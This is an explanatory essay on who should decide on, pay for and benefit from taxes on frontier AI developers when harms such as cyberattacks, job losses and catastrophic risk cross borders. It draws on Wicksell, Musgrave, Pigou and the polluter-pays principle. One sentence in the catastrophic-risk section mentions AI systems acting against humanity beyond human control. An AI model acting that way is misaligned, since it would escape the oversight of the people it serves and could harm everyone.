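# Who should decide on, pay and benefit from taxes on frontier AI whose harms cross borders

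## What a tax on frontier AI is, and why its voters, payers and beneficiaries differ

A tax on frontier AI is a compulsory payment to a public body from the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, or from the firms that supply or use those models. Most of the companies that train them are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek). US senators, economists and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed versions of such a tax. Some want to discourage harm, some want to spread the wealth that AI brings, and some want to pay for the officials who oversee it.

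Every tax has people who decide on it, people who pay it and people who benefit from it. In a town that pays for its own street lights, these three groups are nearly the same. Residents elect the council that sets the property tax, pay the tax, and use the lights. If the council wastes the money, the people who paid can vote it out. The three groups overlap less under national taxes, though for some taxes they are still close to the same. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* gives the examples of the US gasoline tax, which pays for highways, and the British television fee, which supports the BBC. Drivers and viewers pay for what they use, and nearly all of them can vote in the country that sets the charge.

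The people who vote on a frontier AI tax, pay it and benefit from it often live in different countries. A developer in California can train a model that a criminal in a second country uses to rob a firm in a third. The robbed firm's customers can't vote in California, and no government has to give them a share of the tax the developer pays.

### Three purposes

The usual legal definition of a tax comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the world's work on tax rules. It defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority", where "unrequited" means that the payer gets nothing specific in return. The definition allows a body above the state to impose a tax, which matters for some AI proposals. "Levy" is a wider term that covers taxes as well as fees and contributions that a public body can compel.

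An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity causes to people who are not party to it. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could use taxes to deal with such harms, and factory smoke was among his examples. A corrective tax (or Pigouvian tax) equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Suppose an extra hour of computing earns a developer $10, costs it $8 and does $3 of harm to outsiders. Without a tax, the developer runs its computers for the extra hour and gains $2, but the developer and outsiders together lose $1. With a $3 tax, the developer would lose $1 on the hour, so it leaves the computers idle. The tax discourages harmful computing in this way whatever the government does with the revenue from hours that are still profitable.

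Borders matter because a government may count only the harm to its own residents. If $2.50 of the $3 of harm falls on foreigners, such a government sets the tax at 50 cents. The developer still makes $1.50 on the hour, so the harm happens anyway.

A revenue tax is meant to raise money, so the government looks for something to tax that the payer will not give up to escape the tax. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, and that a tax that raises substantial revenue therefore probably does little to slow AI down.

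*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible taxes and the harms they might address, gives three purposes for taxing AI: correcting harm, sharing gains and funding oversight. Each purpose implies a different payer. To correct harm, a government has to charge whoever can reduce the harmful activity. To share gains, it charges whoever has made the most money, so a company could owe a lot without having harmed anyone. To fund oversight, it charges the firms that need oversight, as US tobacco companies pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco.

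The beneficiaries differ too. A corrective tax helps people by preventing harm to them, even if they receive none of the revenue. Money for sharing gains might go to displaced workers, to writers whose books were used as training data, or to households with higher electricity bills. Money for oversight goes first to an agency. If the agency does its job, foreigners benefit as well, because a model made safer in one country is also safer in others. But Faivre and Cen stress that revenue can end up in unrelated spending unless the law earmarks it for a stated use.

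### What a government could tax

The base of a tax is the thing the government measures and charges for. Five bases come up most often in the debate over AI:

- Computing power: the government charges for the calculations that go into training or running a model, so the base shrinks as developers learn to train more efficiently.
- Tokens: the government charges for each small piece of text that a model reads or writes.
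- Revenue: the developer owes a percentage of its sales, even in a year when it loses money.
- Profit: the developer owes a percentage of what remains after costs, or only of the part above an ordinary return, which makes it a windfall-profit tax.
- Company shares: the developer pays in stock instead of cash and the public becomes a part-owner, as under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill.

Tokens look like the easiest of these to count because, as National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* argues, AI providers already track them and bill for them. But in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can say what one token is when software can divide and rearrange data without limit. Billing records resolve much of this problem for sales to outside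 customers, but they help less when a company runs its own model for its own purposes. National Law Review also describes a token tax as potentially unfair, since some models produce far more tokens than others for the same task, and two firms could owe different amounts for identical work.

Whether a tax falls on revenue or profit can decide whether a developer pays anything. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a one-time accounting charge, chiefly on debt that converts into shares. Without the charge, the company still lost more than $8 billion. A 1 percent tax on revenue would have raised $163 million over those six months, while a profit tax would have raised nothing. The $163 million is more than twice the $73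 million that the US standards agency NIST requested for its AI work in fiscal 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not pay the US federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*.

Some of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list fall legally on parties other than the developer, such as data-centre operators, chip importers, employers who automate, or wealthy investors. Whoever legally pays a tax may pass the cost on to someone else through higher prices.

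### Where the developers, customers and victims are

Development is concentrated in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 59 notable AI models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. An earlier snapshot of the same data had five from South Korea and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI reported that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models in that snapshot. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because researchers at Epoch AI pick the models by hand and also consider historical importance and citations. A stricter standard would probably shorten the list of countries.

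The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic put the American share of activity on Claude.ai, its chat service, at only 21.6 percent that year, with India second. The gap is wide, though the two figures measure different things, since most of the company's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount they use and much less comes from subscriptions.

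The gap is wider for ChatGPT. Almost 90 percent of its roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, and only about 5 percent of all users pay, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. By November 2026 India had more weekly users than any other country, an OpenAI executive said in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He also described how hard it is to turn that use into subscriptions. A country can therefore have very many users but little sales revenue to tax.

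Victims are harder to locate than customers because people can be harmed without using the product. Where victims live depends on the kind of harm.

### Four kinds of harm that cross borders

Cyberattacks are the most direct example. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April through June, according to *Double Trouble*, published by Nippon.com that November. From April 1 to October 16 it received 2,094 reports, up from 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The leaked records covered some 260 million individuals, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear more than once.

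It is less certain how much of this damage AI caused. Investigators think attackers used AI in many of the breaches, but the regulator's totals do not separate those cases. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, security experts describe criminals who use commercial AI models to find targets and break in. The newspaper judges both countries' new laws inadequate, especially against hackers abroad. The experts do not name the developers of those models, and taxing developers for the damage would require knowing who they are.

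Frontier AI can also reduce employment and tax revenue outside the developer's home country. If a French company replaces an employee with a subscription to an American model, France loses the income tax and social contributions on the wage. It may collect value-added tax on what the company sells, but the developer records any profit on the subscription in the United States or in a tax haven. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government reported on a worst-case projection by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, in which displacement of workers could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent. The loss could be so large because income tax makes up about 46 percent of tax revenue in Canada and 52.4 percent in France.

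That is a projection of a bad case, and others doubt it. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation says that AI has so far made employees more productive instead of replacing them, and the US Congressional Budget Office left open in 2024 that new jobs might make up for lost ones. Faivre and Cen count the knock-on costs of replacing workers as externalities, such as weaker public budgets when more people need support, but they don't count the replacement itself. Most economists would also leave it out, since workers often lose out to cheaper competitors and this isn't treated as a harm like pollution. Poorer countries have less room to absorb the knock-on costs. DT Next's *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy*, an opinion article, argues that these countries already need more tax from multinational companies after drastic cuts in aid.

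Only some of AI's environmental harm crosses borders. Training xAI's Grok 4 produced an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, up from 59,200 for Grok 3, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever the data centre stands, but the world emits tens of billions of tons a year, so one training run adds very little. Running models also takes power, and the index puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak.

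Other costs stay near the site. In Ohio the utility AEP told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The street-light model still works for costs like these. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use, and Virginians who live beside the data centres can vote on how to spend it. Faivre and Cen caution that where a green tax already covers carbon emissions, a second tax on AI would charge for the same harm twice.

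Catastrophic risk is the hardest to quantify. It covers loss of control, in which AI systems act against humanity and people cannot stop them, and severe misuse, such as building a biological weapon that kills a large part of a population. Such an event would cross borders, and it could harm future generations or prevent them from existing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share-offering documents, as Muppidi and Hirsch report. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves in court, so the warning is little evidence of how likely such an event is.

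To set a corrective tax, a government would have to estimate what the models can do, how probable a catastrophe is and how much harm it would cause. Faivre and Cen call all three "inherently speculative" and offer no probability. The size of the tax depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, the expected harm, and therefore the tax, is $100 billion. If it adds one in a million, the tax is $100 million, which Anthropic could have paid out of about a day's revenue in early 2026. For this kind of risk Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess profits, which raise money from the firms that gain most but do not put a price on the danger.

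The table shows the simplest arrangement, in which the developer's home country levies the tax. The fourth column lists who would benefit if the revenue went where the harm occurred.

| Harm | Who decides | Who pays | Who would benefit | Where the roles separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Home-country voters | Developers | Companies and people whose data criminals steal, in any country | Victims abroad have no vote |
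| Lost jobs and tax revenue abroad | Home-country voters | Developers | Workers and treasuries in user countries | One country collects while others lose revenue |
| Environmental costs | Home-country voters | Developers and data-centre operators | Neighbours of data centres, and everyone whom climate change affects | Neighbours can vote; foreigners cannot |
| Catastrophic risk | Home-country voters alive today | Today's developers | Everyone alive, and people not yet born | Foreigners have no vote, and future people have none anywhere |

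## The view that the same people should decide, pay and benefit

In the town with street lights, the same residents decide, pay and benefit. Many economists who study public finance judge other taxes against that arrangement. Under the matching principle, also called fiscal equivalence, the same people should decide on a public measure, pay for it and benefit from it. Otherwise, voters who receive a benefit at someone else's expense will choose too much of it, and voters who pay for a benefit that goes to someone else will choose too little.

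### Four versions of the principle

The strictest and oldest version of this view comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's 1896 essay *A New Principle of Just Taxation*. When people buy bread, nobody has to pay more than they think it is worth, and Wicksell wanted taxes to meet that standard. Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell* that Wicksell objected to parliaments deciding taxes separately from spending, because members then never had to weigh one against the other.

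Wicksell's solution was to have parliament vote on each spending proposal together with the tax to pay for it, and to pass the package only if all or nearly all members agreed. Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 20 to Anna, 15 to Ben and 5 to Carla. If each pays 10, Carla loses 5 and votes no. If they instead pay 15, 11 and 4, all three gain and the package passes. If the project were worth only 25 in total, no division of the cost would satisfy everyone. Wicksell concluded that parliament should drop a project if nobody can find an acceptable division. He considered that failure the only possible proof that the project was not worth its cost.

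Wicksell accepted large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths, instead of requiring unanimity. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) explains that a unanimity rule would let a single member block what nearly everyone wanted, or demand something in return for not blocking it. Sixteen US states now require more than a simple majority to raise taxes, but Filoso points out that their rules cover only the tax, not the spending.

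Wicksell matched all three roles person by person, but his rule applies within a single parliament and doesn't cover which people that parliament should represent. The American economist Mancur Olson took up that question of territory in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969), which gave the principle its technical name. As von Hagen (2002) states Olson's rule in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the area that benefits from a policy should coincide with the borders of the government that runs and finances it. If the benefits reach past the border, the government ignores the outsiders and does too little. If they cover only a small part of the country, everyone else pays for something they never use.

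Olson is mainly concerned with payers and beneficiaries. Deciders are involved because the government that finances a policy also runs it. Feld, in a conference report also called *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, says Olson wanted all three groups to be the same. Later economists usually use Olson's idea this way, but von Hagen reads it somewhat more narrowly.

Wallace Oates started with the deciders instead. His 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* described an ideal of "perfect correspondence", in which the jurisdiction that chooses how much of a public good to provide contains exactly the people who use it. Those people also pay, because the government charges them according to their benefit. Under his better-known decentralisation theorem, letting each area choose its own level of a service does at least as well as imposing one level on all, provided that central provision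 saves no money and the service has no effects on other areas. The second condition is far from met for frontier AI, so the theorem can't show that each country should set its own AI levy.

The economist Richard Musgrave gave the fullest statement of this view in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism* (Musgrave 1971), where he wrote that a public good should be "determined (voted upon) and financed by the group of people who will benefit". He and his student Polinsky had already set out much the same rule in *Revenue Sharing*, with street lights as one example. In the 1971 lecture, he added a warning that a government can "export" its taxes to people outside the voting public, through trade or foreign ownership of companies. In his ideal system, a higher level of government would stop this.

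He made one exception, for government services that lower the cost of an exported product. Foreign buyers may pay for such a service through the product's price. An oversight fee on AI developers could qualify if official safety testing replaced tests that the developers would otherwise have to pay for. A tax on American developers would not qualify if it raised prices in India and paid for tax cuts in Ohio.

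### Two votes that go wrong

A government that counts only the harm to its own residents will set a corrective tax too low. Votes on spending go wrong in a similar way, but they can lead to too much spending as well as too little.

Suppose a developer's home country considers a levy to pay for safety testing. Through higher prices and lower profits, the levy would cost the country $30 for every $100 of harm from cyberattacks that it prevented. Only $10 of that harm would have fallen at home. Voters would be paying $30 to save themselves $10, so they would reject a measure that would have left the world $70 better off. Even voters who care a little about foreigners would reject it if they valued a dollar of harm to foreigners at less than 22 cents.

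Now suppose the country considers a levy on AI subscriptions that raises 30 for a domestic programme worth only 15 to voters. Many of the developer's customers live abroad, so when the developer raises its prices, foreigners bear 20 of the 30. Voters approve the levy because they pay 10 for something worth 15 to them, even though it costs more in total than it is worth.

| | Safety-testing levy | Subscription levy |
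|---|---|---|
| Cost to voters | 30 | 10 |
| Cost to foreigners | 0 | 20 |
| Benefit to voters | 10 | 15 |
| Benefit to foreigners | 90 | 0 |
| Voters' gain or loss | −20 | +5 |
| Everyone's gain or loss | +70 | −15 |
| Outcome | Voters reject it | Voters approve it |

How much of the subscription levy foreigners bear depends on its incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of the tax rather than who sends the money to the treasury. If customers in Brazil can switch to a Chinese model, an American developer can't raise its price there by much, so its shareholders, some of whom are also foreigners, bear more of the levy.

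The importing country can also export a tax. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explain in Econlib's edition of *The Power to Tax* that a tax on an import falls mostly on foreign suppliers if they will keep selling at a lower price and domestic buyers would cut back sharply at a higher one. A developer that has already paid to train its model may well be such a supplier, since serving one more country costs it far less than the training did.

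### Making the circles match

When the three groups differ, a government can try to change who belongs to them. The most direct way is to give the decision to a larger jurisdiction. A parliament that represented everyone in both examples would approve the levy in the first, where the benefits are 100 and the costs 30, and refuse it in the second, where the benefits are only 15 and the costs are still 30.

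For catastrophic risk from AI, a jurisdiction of the right size would cover the whole world, and no legislature does. Creating one would also have a drawback, because people in different countries disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress, and a single worldwide levy would override those differences. Von Hagen adds that the weaker the voters' control over the central government, the stronger the case for leaving decisions at a lower level. A world AI authority would probably consist of officials appointed by governments, and an Indonesian farmer, for example, would have very little control over it.

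His compromise is for the centre to set a minimum and let local governments go further. For AI, governments might agree on a levy of at least 1 percent of developers' revenue, and a more cautious country could charge 3 percent. The minimum would limit the first kind of error, in which a country does too little for foreigners. It would not limit the second, because a country that shifts its taxes onto foreigners would willingly charge more than the minimum.

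A special-purpose body is less ambitious. Musgrave imagined people belonging to several "service clubs", one with close neighbours for local services and others covering a radius of 100 or 1,000 miles. While the European Community was preparing its single market, Casella and Frey (1992) worked towards an economic theory of these overlapping jurisdictions in *Federalism and clubs*. For AI, countries whose companies suffer cyberattacks could form one body that charges a levy and pays for shared defences, and a separate, larger body could deal with catastrophic risk.

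Musgrave himself doubted the idea because he thought the system would be extremely complex and that separate bodies would prevent bargains across subjects. India might accept a costly rule on catastrophic risk in return for money for displaced workers, but it could not make that trade if one body handled the risk and another the workers. Another problem is that, unless the developers' home countries join, an AI club can tax only what developers sell to its members and cannot control how they train their models.

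Governments can also keep existing borders and make payments across them. In the first example, the home country loses 20 from the levy and foreigners gain 90, so any payment to the home country between 20 and 90 makes both sides better off. If foreign governments pay 25, the home country gains 5 overall and foreigners gain 65. Foreign governments can also use a matching grant. If it covers 90 percent of the cost, in line with the foreigners' share of the benefit, voters at home pay 3 for a benefit of 10 and approve the levy.

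In the second example, foreigners could pay the country to drop its levy, since they lose 20 from it and its voters gain only 5. But once one country receives such a payment, others have a reason to threaten taxes they never meant to impose.

Musgrave thought bargains between governments had a fair chance because so few governments take part. With frontier AI, only the few countries with frontier developers would receive payments, but nearly 200 would make them. Each of those 200 gains from a safer model whether or not it contributes, so each would play down how much it fears AI in the hope that others will pay. Filoso cites a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showing that no method of financing a shared good can guarantee at once that people have no reason to lie about its value to them, that they get the efficient amount, and that the budget balances.

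Experience within a single country is also discouraging. Von Hagen cites a 1988 study by the economist Robert Inman, who found at best a very weak link between US federal grants and the spillovers that were supposed to justify them. The US government at least has a single treasury and good records of what the states spend, while governments bargaining over AI would have no common treasury and no agreed estimate of the harm.

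### Redistribution

If the same people must pay and benefit, a government apparently can't tax the rich to support the poor. That would rule out one of the three purposes of AI taxes. For example, when a tax on shareholders in California supports clerks in Manila who lost their jobs to software, the shareholders get little or nothing in return.

Wicksell recognised this difficulty, writing that justice in taxation presupposes a just distribution of property and income. Shibata (2005), in *Separating and Combining Fiscal Functions*, treats that remark as the origin of Musgrave's later theory. Thomas reports that Wicksell favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes, so that people would start from a fairer position before they voted on anything else. Filoso notes that such taxes leave the rich worse off, so the rich would vote them down under a unanimity rule. Wicksell never found a way for the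 same voting rule to secure both consent and a fair starting point.

Musgrave dealt with this problem by splitting the budget. One branch redistributes income by majority decision and charges people according to their ability to pay. The other provides public services and follows the matching principle. He assigned redistribution to the national government because if a town redistributes generously, the rich move away and the poor move in. He argued that redistribution has to be uniform across the whole area within which workers and capital move freely.

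In 1971 that area was roughly the nation. Its boundary is harder to draw for AI, because investors can move their money abroad far more easily than clerks in Manila can move to California. Musgrave gives a good reason to tax AI wealth at the federal level instead of in California alone. His reasoning also suggests that heavy taxes on AI capital need an authority wider than any one country. No such authority exists, so under his division of the budget the clerks in Manila have no claim on anyone who could pay.

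Another defence of the principle defines "benefit" more broadly. Von Hagen notes that if well-off citizens dislike seeing poverty around them, support for the poor benefits the rich too, and so fits the principle. This argument has some force within a city but is weaker when the poor live 7,000 miles away, unless voters in rich countries care about foreign workers or fear the instability that mass unemployment might bring.

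Shibata suggests, more practically, putting compensation in the same package as the public measure. His example is a bridge that would put ferry crews out of work. The crews may oppose the bridge because they would lose their wages, even if it is worth more to them than the tax they would pay for it. Electricians who build data centres might oppose a safety levy for the same reason. If the package also pays these workers for lost work, everyone can gain. Compensation can win consent for a measure that would otherwise fail, but it goes only to people whom the measure hurts. People who were already poor, or whom AI has already put out of work, get nothing from it.

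### The veto

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock revived Wicksell's rule in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, and one of their own examples shows what is wrong with it. In the chapter that Econlib lists as *The Rule of Unanimity*, they describe a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. Everyone could agree to tax the neighbours whose property the smoke damages and use the money to subsidise the factory's smoke filter. The neighbours gain because they would rather pay than breathe smoke, and the factory gains or breaks even. Buchanan and Tullock present this as a merit of unanimity, but to many readers it looks like paying the factory to stop doing harm.

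A developer with a veto would be in the factory's position. Suppose it could spend 8 to make a model much less useful to criminals, which would spare other people 20 of damage. It could refuse every levy until the victims paid it at least 8, and it might get close to 20 by holding out. This reverses the polluter-pays principle, the rule that whoever causes a harm should bear its cost. The matching grant in the earlier example does the same, since foreigners who would have been victims pay 27 of the 30.

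Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, objects to consent rules more broadly. If every change requires everyone's agreement, anyone who is comfortable under the present arrangement can block changes to it. For example, one person could keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while a neighbour's sick child goes without food.

Defenders of unanimity answer the charge that their rule favors polluters by pointing out that a majority can also impose harm. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock compare soot on a man's laundry with a tax he pays unwillingly for services to people in another area, since both are costs that others impose on him. Requiring his consent prevents such a tax. If stopping the soot is worth more than it costs, a bargain that satisfies everyone must exist.

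The existence of a bargain doesn't settle who should pay whom, because the result depends on the factory starting with the right to emit smoke. If the neighbours had a right to clean air, the factory would have to buy their consent. If people had a similar right not to be put at risk by AI, requiring unanimous consent would give each of them a veto, and a single cautious person could stop a model from being released. Unanimity protects whatever rights people start with, and the dispute over AI is largely about what those rights are.

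Buchanan and Tullock recommend unanimity only for choosing the rules for later votes, not for everyday decisions. Getting everyone to agree takes time and effort, which *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also on Econlib, treats as the economic reason for accepting less than unanimity. When people choose the rules, nobody knows which later votes they will lose, so they may all agree to majority rule and accept occasional defeats so that decisions get made.

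This is their best reply, but it fits towns and nations better than frontier AI. The United States is home to leading developers and Kenya is not, and neither can expect that to change from one vote to the next. Countries are less certain about who will be harmed, because American companies also suffer cyberattacks and a catastrophe would harm everyone. This gives home countries some reason of their own to agree to common rules.

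Musgrave's version of the principle doesn't require near-unanimity, since a majority within the affected area can tax the factory against its will. This removes the factory's veto but risks giving a community too much of a service when some residents benefit more from it than others, a problem described in *Fiscal Equivalence*, an article on paying for local police and courts. The veto is harder to remove between countries because a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The United States or China can therefore keep its own developers out of any worldwide levy.

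### Taxation without representation

American colonists made "no taxation without representation" famous in the 1760s, when the British Parliament taxed them although they elected none of its members. The slogan means that people who pay a tax should have a say in it, but it doesn't cover who should benefit.

Most countries tax people and companies that cannot vote there, so they would be violating the slogan if it applied to every tax. Companies pay tax wherever they do enough business, although they have no vote. Tourists pay sales taxes, and immigrants often pay income tax for years before they can vote. A foreigner who owns shares in an AI developer bears part of the American tax on its profits but cannot vote in American elections.

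Paying a tax doesn't entitle an AI developer to vote on it. A company can't be poorer in the way that a person can, so any tax on it falls on its owners, workers or customers. Most of those who live in the taxing country can vote there, and giving the company a vote as well would count its owners twice. This argument doesn't cover foreign owners and customers, who may bear some of the tax without having a vote.

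Defenders of the matching principle can treat foreigners who bear part of a tax in two ways. Musgrave's strict position is that a government should not make foreigners bear its taxes unless they get something for the money. On that view, a profit tax is suspect to the extent that foreign shareholders bear it, and part of nearly every corporate tax in the world would be unacceptable. The looser position is that foreigners consent in other ways. They chose to buy the shares or the subscription, they can sell or cancel, and their own governments can negotiate tax treaties for them. These options protect an investor with a diversified portfolio, but they offer less protection to a small company that has built its business on one model, and they give foreigners the chance to leave instead of a vote. The colonists' complaint best fits the subscription levy in the second example, because foreigners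 bear two thirds of it and receive nothing.

If thieves use an American model to steal a Japanese patient's medical records, the slogan taken literally gives the patient no say, because nobody has taxed the patient. But Buchanan and Tullock's comparison between soot and an unwanted tax also applies here, so anyone who objects to the tax because it imposes a cost without consent has the same reason to object to the risk of such a theft. The all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, starts from the objection to the risk. By that reasoning the patient has at least as good a claim to be heard as the foreign shareholder, who chose to buy the stock.

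## The view that developers should pay for the harm they cause

The matching principle is hard to apply to the Japanese patient, who neither votes on the American tax nor pays it. Another view starts with the harm the patient suffers. On this view, a developer should pay because its models harm other people, and in proportion to that harm, wherever those people live.

Two arguments support this view, one about efficiency and one about fairness. People often use both at once because both imply that developers should pay. But the arguments differ on how much developers should pay and, more sharply, on who should get the money.

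### Pigou's argument

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compares what an investment earns for the investor with what it adds to society, two amounts that differ because of externalities. His examples include a landowner whose game rabbits overrun a neighbour's land, cars that wear out public roads, and the drinks trade, which increases the need for police and prisons. Buyer and seller cannot fix this by changing their contract because the person harmed is not a party to it, so Pigou turned to the state.

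Suppose a developer can run up to five batches of computing. Each batch earns less than the one before, because the developer serves the best-paying customers first. Each also does more harm than the one before, because criminals use some of the computing for attacks and the same few security teams have to deal with them all.

| Batch | Developer's gain | Harm to others | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
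| First | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Second | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Fifth | 1 | 8 | −7 |

Without a tax, the developer runs all five batches, since even the fifth earns it 1. It gains 25 and other people lose 21, for a net gain of 4. If the government charges 4 a batch, the developer stops after the third, and the net gain rises to 14, the highest for any number of batches. The tax itself doesn't change this total because it only moves money from the developer to the treasury.

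Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, derive the general rule from a model in which pollution harms both consumers and other firms. Pollution is at its best level when the gain from one more unit equals the damage which that unit does to everybody, added up. The tax on each unit should equal the same sum:

tax = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Here d₁ is the harm that one more unit does to the first person, d₂ the harm to the second, and so on for all n people it harms.

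The right tax does not depend on where the people harmed live or whether they can vote. If 3 of the 4 units of harm from the third batch fall on people abroad, the right tax is still 4, whether the US Congress, a world authority or a dictator sets it. Votes do affect whether a government will choose that tax.

The rule assumes that a loss counts the same whoever suffers it, a premise Pigou did not use. His measure was the "national dividend", roughly a country's income. When he discussed English financiers who lend to a foreign government that then goes to war, he subtracted the losses that the war caused to "Englishmen". Extending his rule to the whole world adds a moral claim to the economics. Most people would accept that claim for pollution, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The arithmetic also measures harm in money, so a theft from a clinic in Nairobi may count for less than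 a theft from a richer clinic in New York, even if it hurts patients more.

Setting the rate is difficult because the tax has to equal the harm at the best level of activity, and nobody has observed that level yet. In the example, a government that looked at the fifth batch and charged 8 would stop the developer after the first, and the total gain would be only 8. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, concede that taxes equal to marginal damage have rarely proved feasible. They propose that the government instead choose a target first and then set a charge that should reach it. For example, a government might aim to halve AI-assisted data breaches and raise the charge until breaches fell that far.

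Cropper and Oates add that the tax should apply to the harmful thing itself, not to something that accompanies it. A regulator can measure sulphur in a chimney, but nobody can measure harm as it leaves a data centre. A tax on tokens or computing charges the same rate for a student's essay as for a fraudulent email. It also charges a developer that spends heavily on safeguards as much as one that spends nothing, so it discourages use without making it safer. A lower rate for models that pass safety tests would come closer to Pigou's rule, if the tests were good.

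A tax may be the wrong instrument for catastrophic risk. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators are unsure what it costs firms to cut back, a limit on quantity works better than a price if harm rises steeply past some threshold. A government that underestimates how much developers will pay to keep going may set the tax too low to stop them from crossing it. If AI has such a threshold, Weitzman's result favours a direct limit on training or release.

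When a railway takes traffic from a canal, the canal's owners lose money. Some writers in Pigou's day wanted to count that loss against the railway, but he answered that customers gain at least as much from lower prices as the old producers lose. Many people would like to charge AI developers for the wages of the workers AI replaces, and the same reasoning would exclude those wages from a corrective tax. However, Pigou's proof concerned the owners of old machines, and an office worker who spends a year unemployed suffers more than a drop in the price of their labor. Faivre and Cen cite a newer argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that laid-off workers buy less from other businesses, and that no firm counts this loss when it decides to automate. If they are right, part of the damage from job losses is an externality.

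### Efficiency and blame

The efficiency argument supports charging a developer even if it did nothing wrong, because it may be able to reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, with better safeguards or checks on customers. In a cyberattack, the thief is the obvious wrongdoer, but the police rarely catch a thief in another country. If hospitals could prevent the same thefts for a tenth of the money, it would be more efficient to leave much of the work to them.

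The fairness argument depends much more on what the developer did. Its supporters point out that the developer knew criminals would misuse the model, released it anyway and took the profit. An opponent can answer that a locksmith who sells tools to the public is not a burglar. People who agree with the opponent will reject the fairness argument, but they can still accept Pigou's, which requires only that a charge would reduce harm at less than the harm's cost.

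The arguments also differ on harm that has already happened. The fairness argument requires a developer to pay for last year's thefts, even though a tax on next year's computing cannot undo them. Pigou's rule does not, because it justifies a charge only if the charge changes someone's behaviour.

A third disagreement concerns the harm that remains. In the example, a tax of 4 leaves three batches running, which still do 7 of harm. That is the best result if harm only has to be weighed against gains. It looks worse to someone who thinks no amount of profit can override patients' right to privacy. Faivre and Cen share some of this doubt and suggest that harms to rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poor candidates for taxation.

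Economists also disagree about whether the developer should be the one to pay. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will reach an efficient result without a tax, regardless of who pays whom. Cropper and Oates think this has little relevance to most serious pollution, because thousands of victims can't negotiate with many polluters. The victims of AI-assisted attacks are even more scattered, which would make negotiation harder.

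Cropper and Oates also object on efficiency grounds to paying polluters to stop, as in Buchanan and Tullock's example of the subsidised smoke filter. A subsidy of 10 cents for each pound of sulphur that a factory removes gives it the same reason to clean up as a tax of 10 cents on each pound it emits. But the subsidy raises profits, so more firms enter the industry, and total pollution may rise. A government that paid developers to make each model less dangerous could end up with more developers and a larger number of dangerous models.

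### The polluter-pays principle

Governments adopted a version of this view as an official principle of environmental policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972) introduced it as the "Polluter-Pays Principle". Its aims included making prices reflect the scarcity of clean air and water and avoiding distortions in trade. For example, a country that paid for its steelmakers' filters would give them an advantage over rivals who bought their own.

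The 1972 principle required the polluter to pay only for the prevention and control measures that public authorities chose to keep the environment in "an acceptable state", not for the damage that remained. Suppose a factory's filter costs 5 and cuts the damage from 20 to 6. Under the 1972 principle the factory pays 5, while under Pigou's rule it also pays a tax on the emissions that still do damage. The 1972 text also expressly excluded pollution that crosses borders, so it is weak support for a levy on behalf of foreigners.

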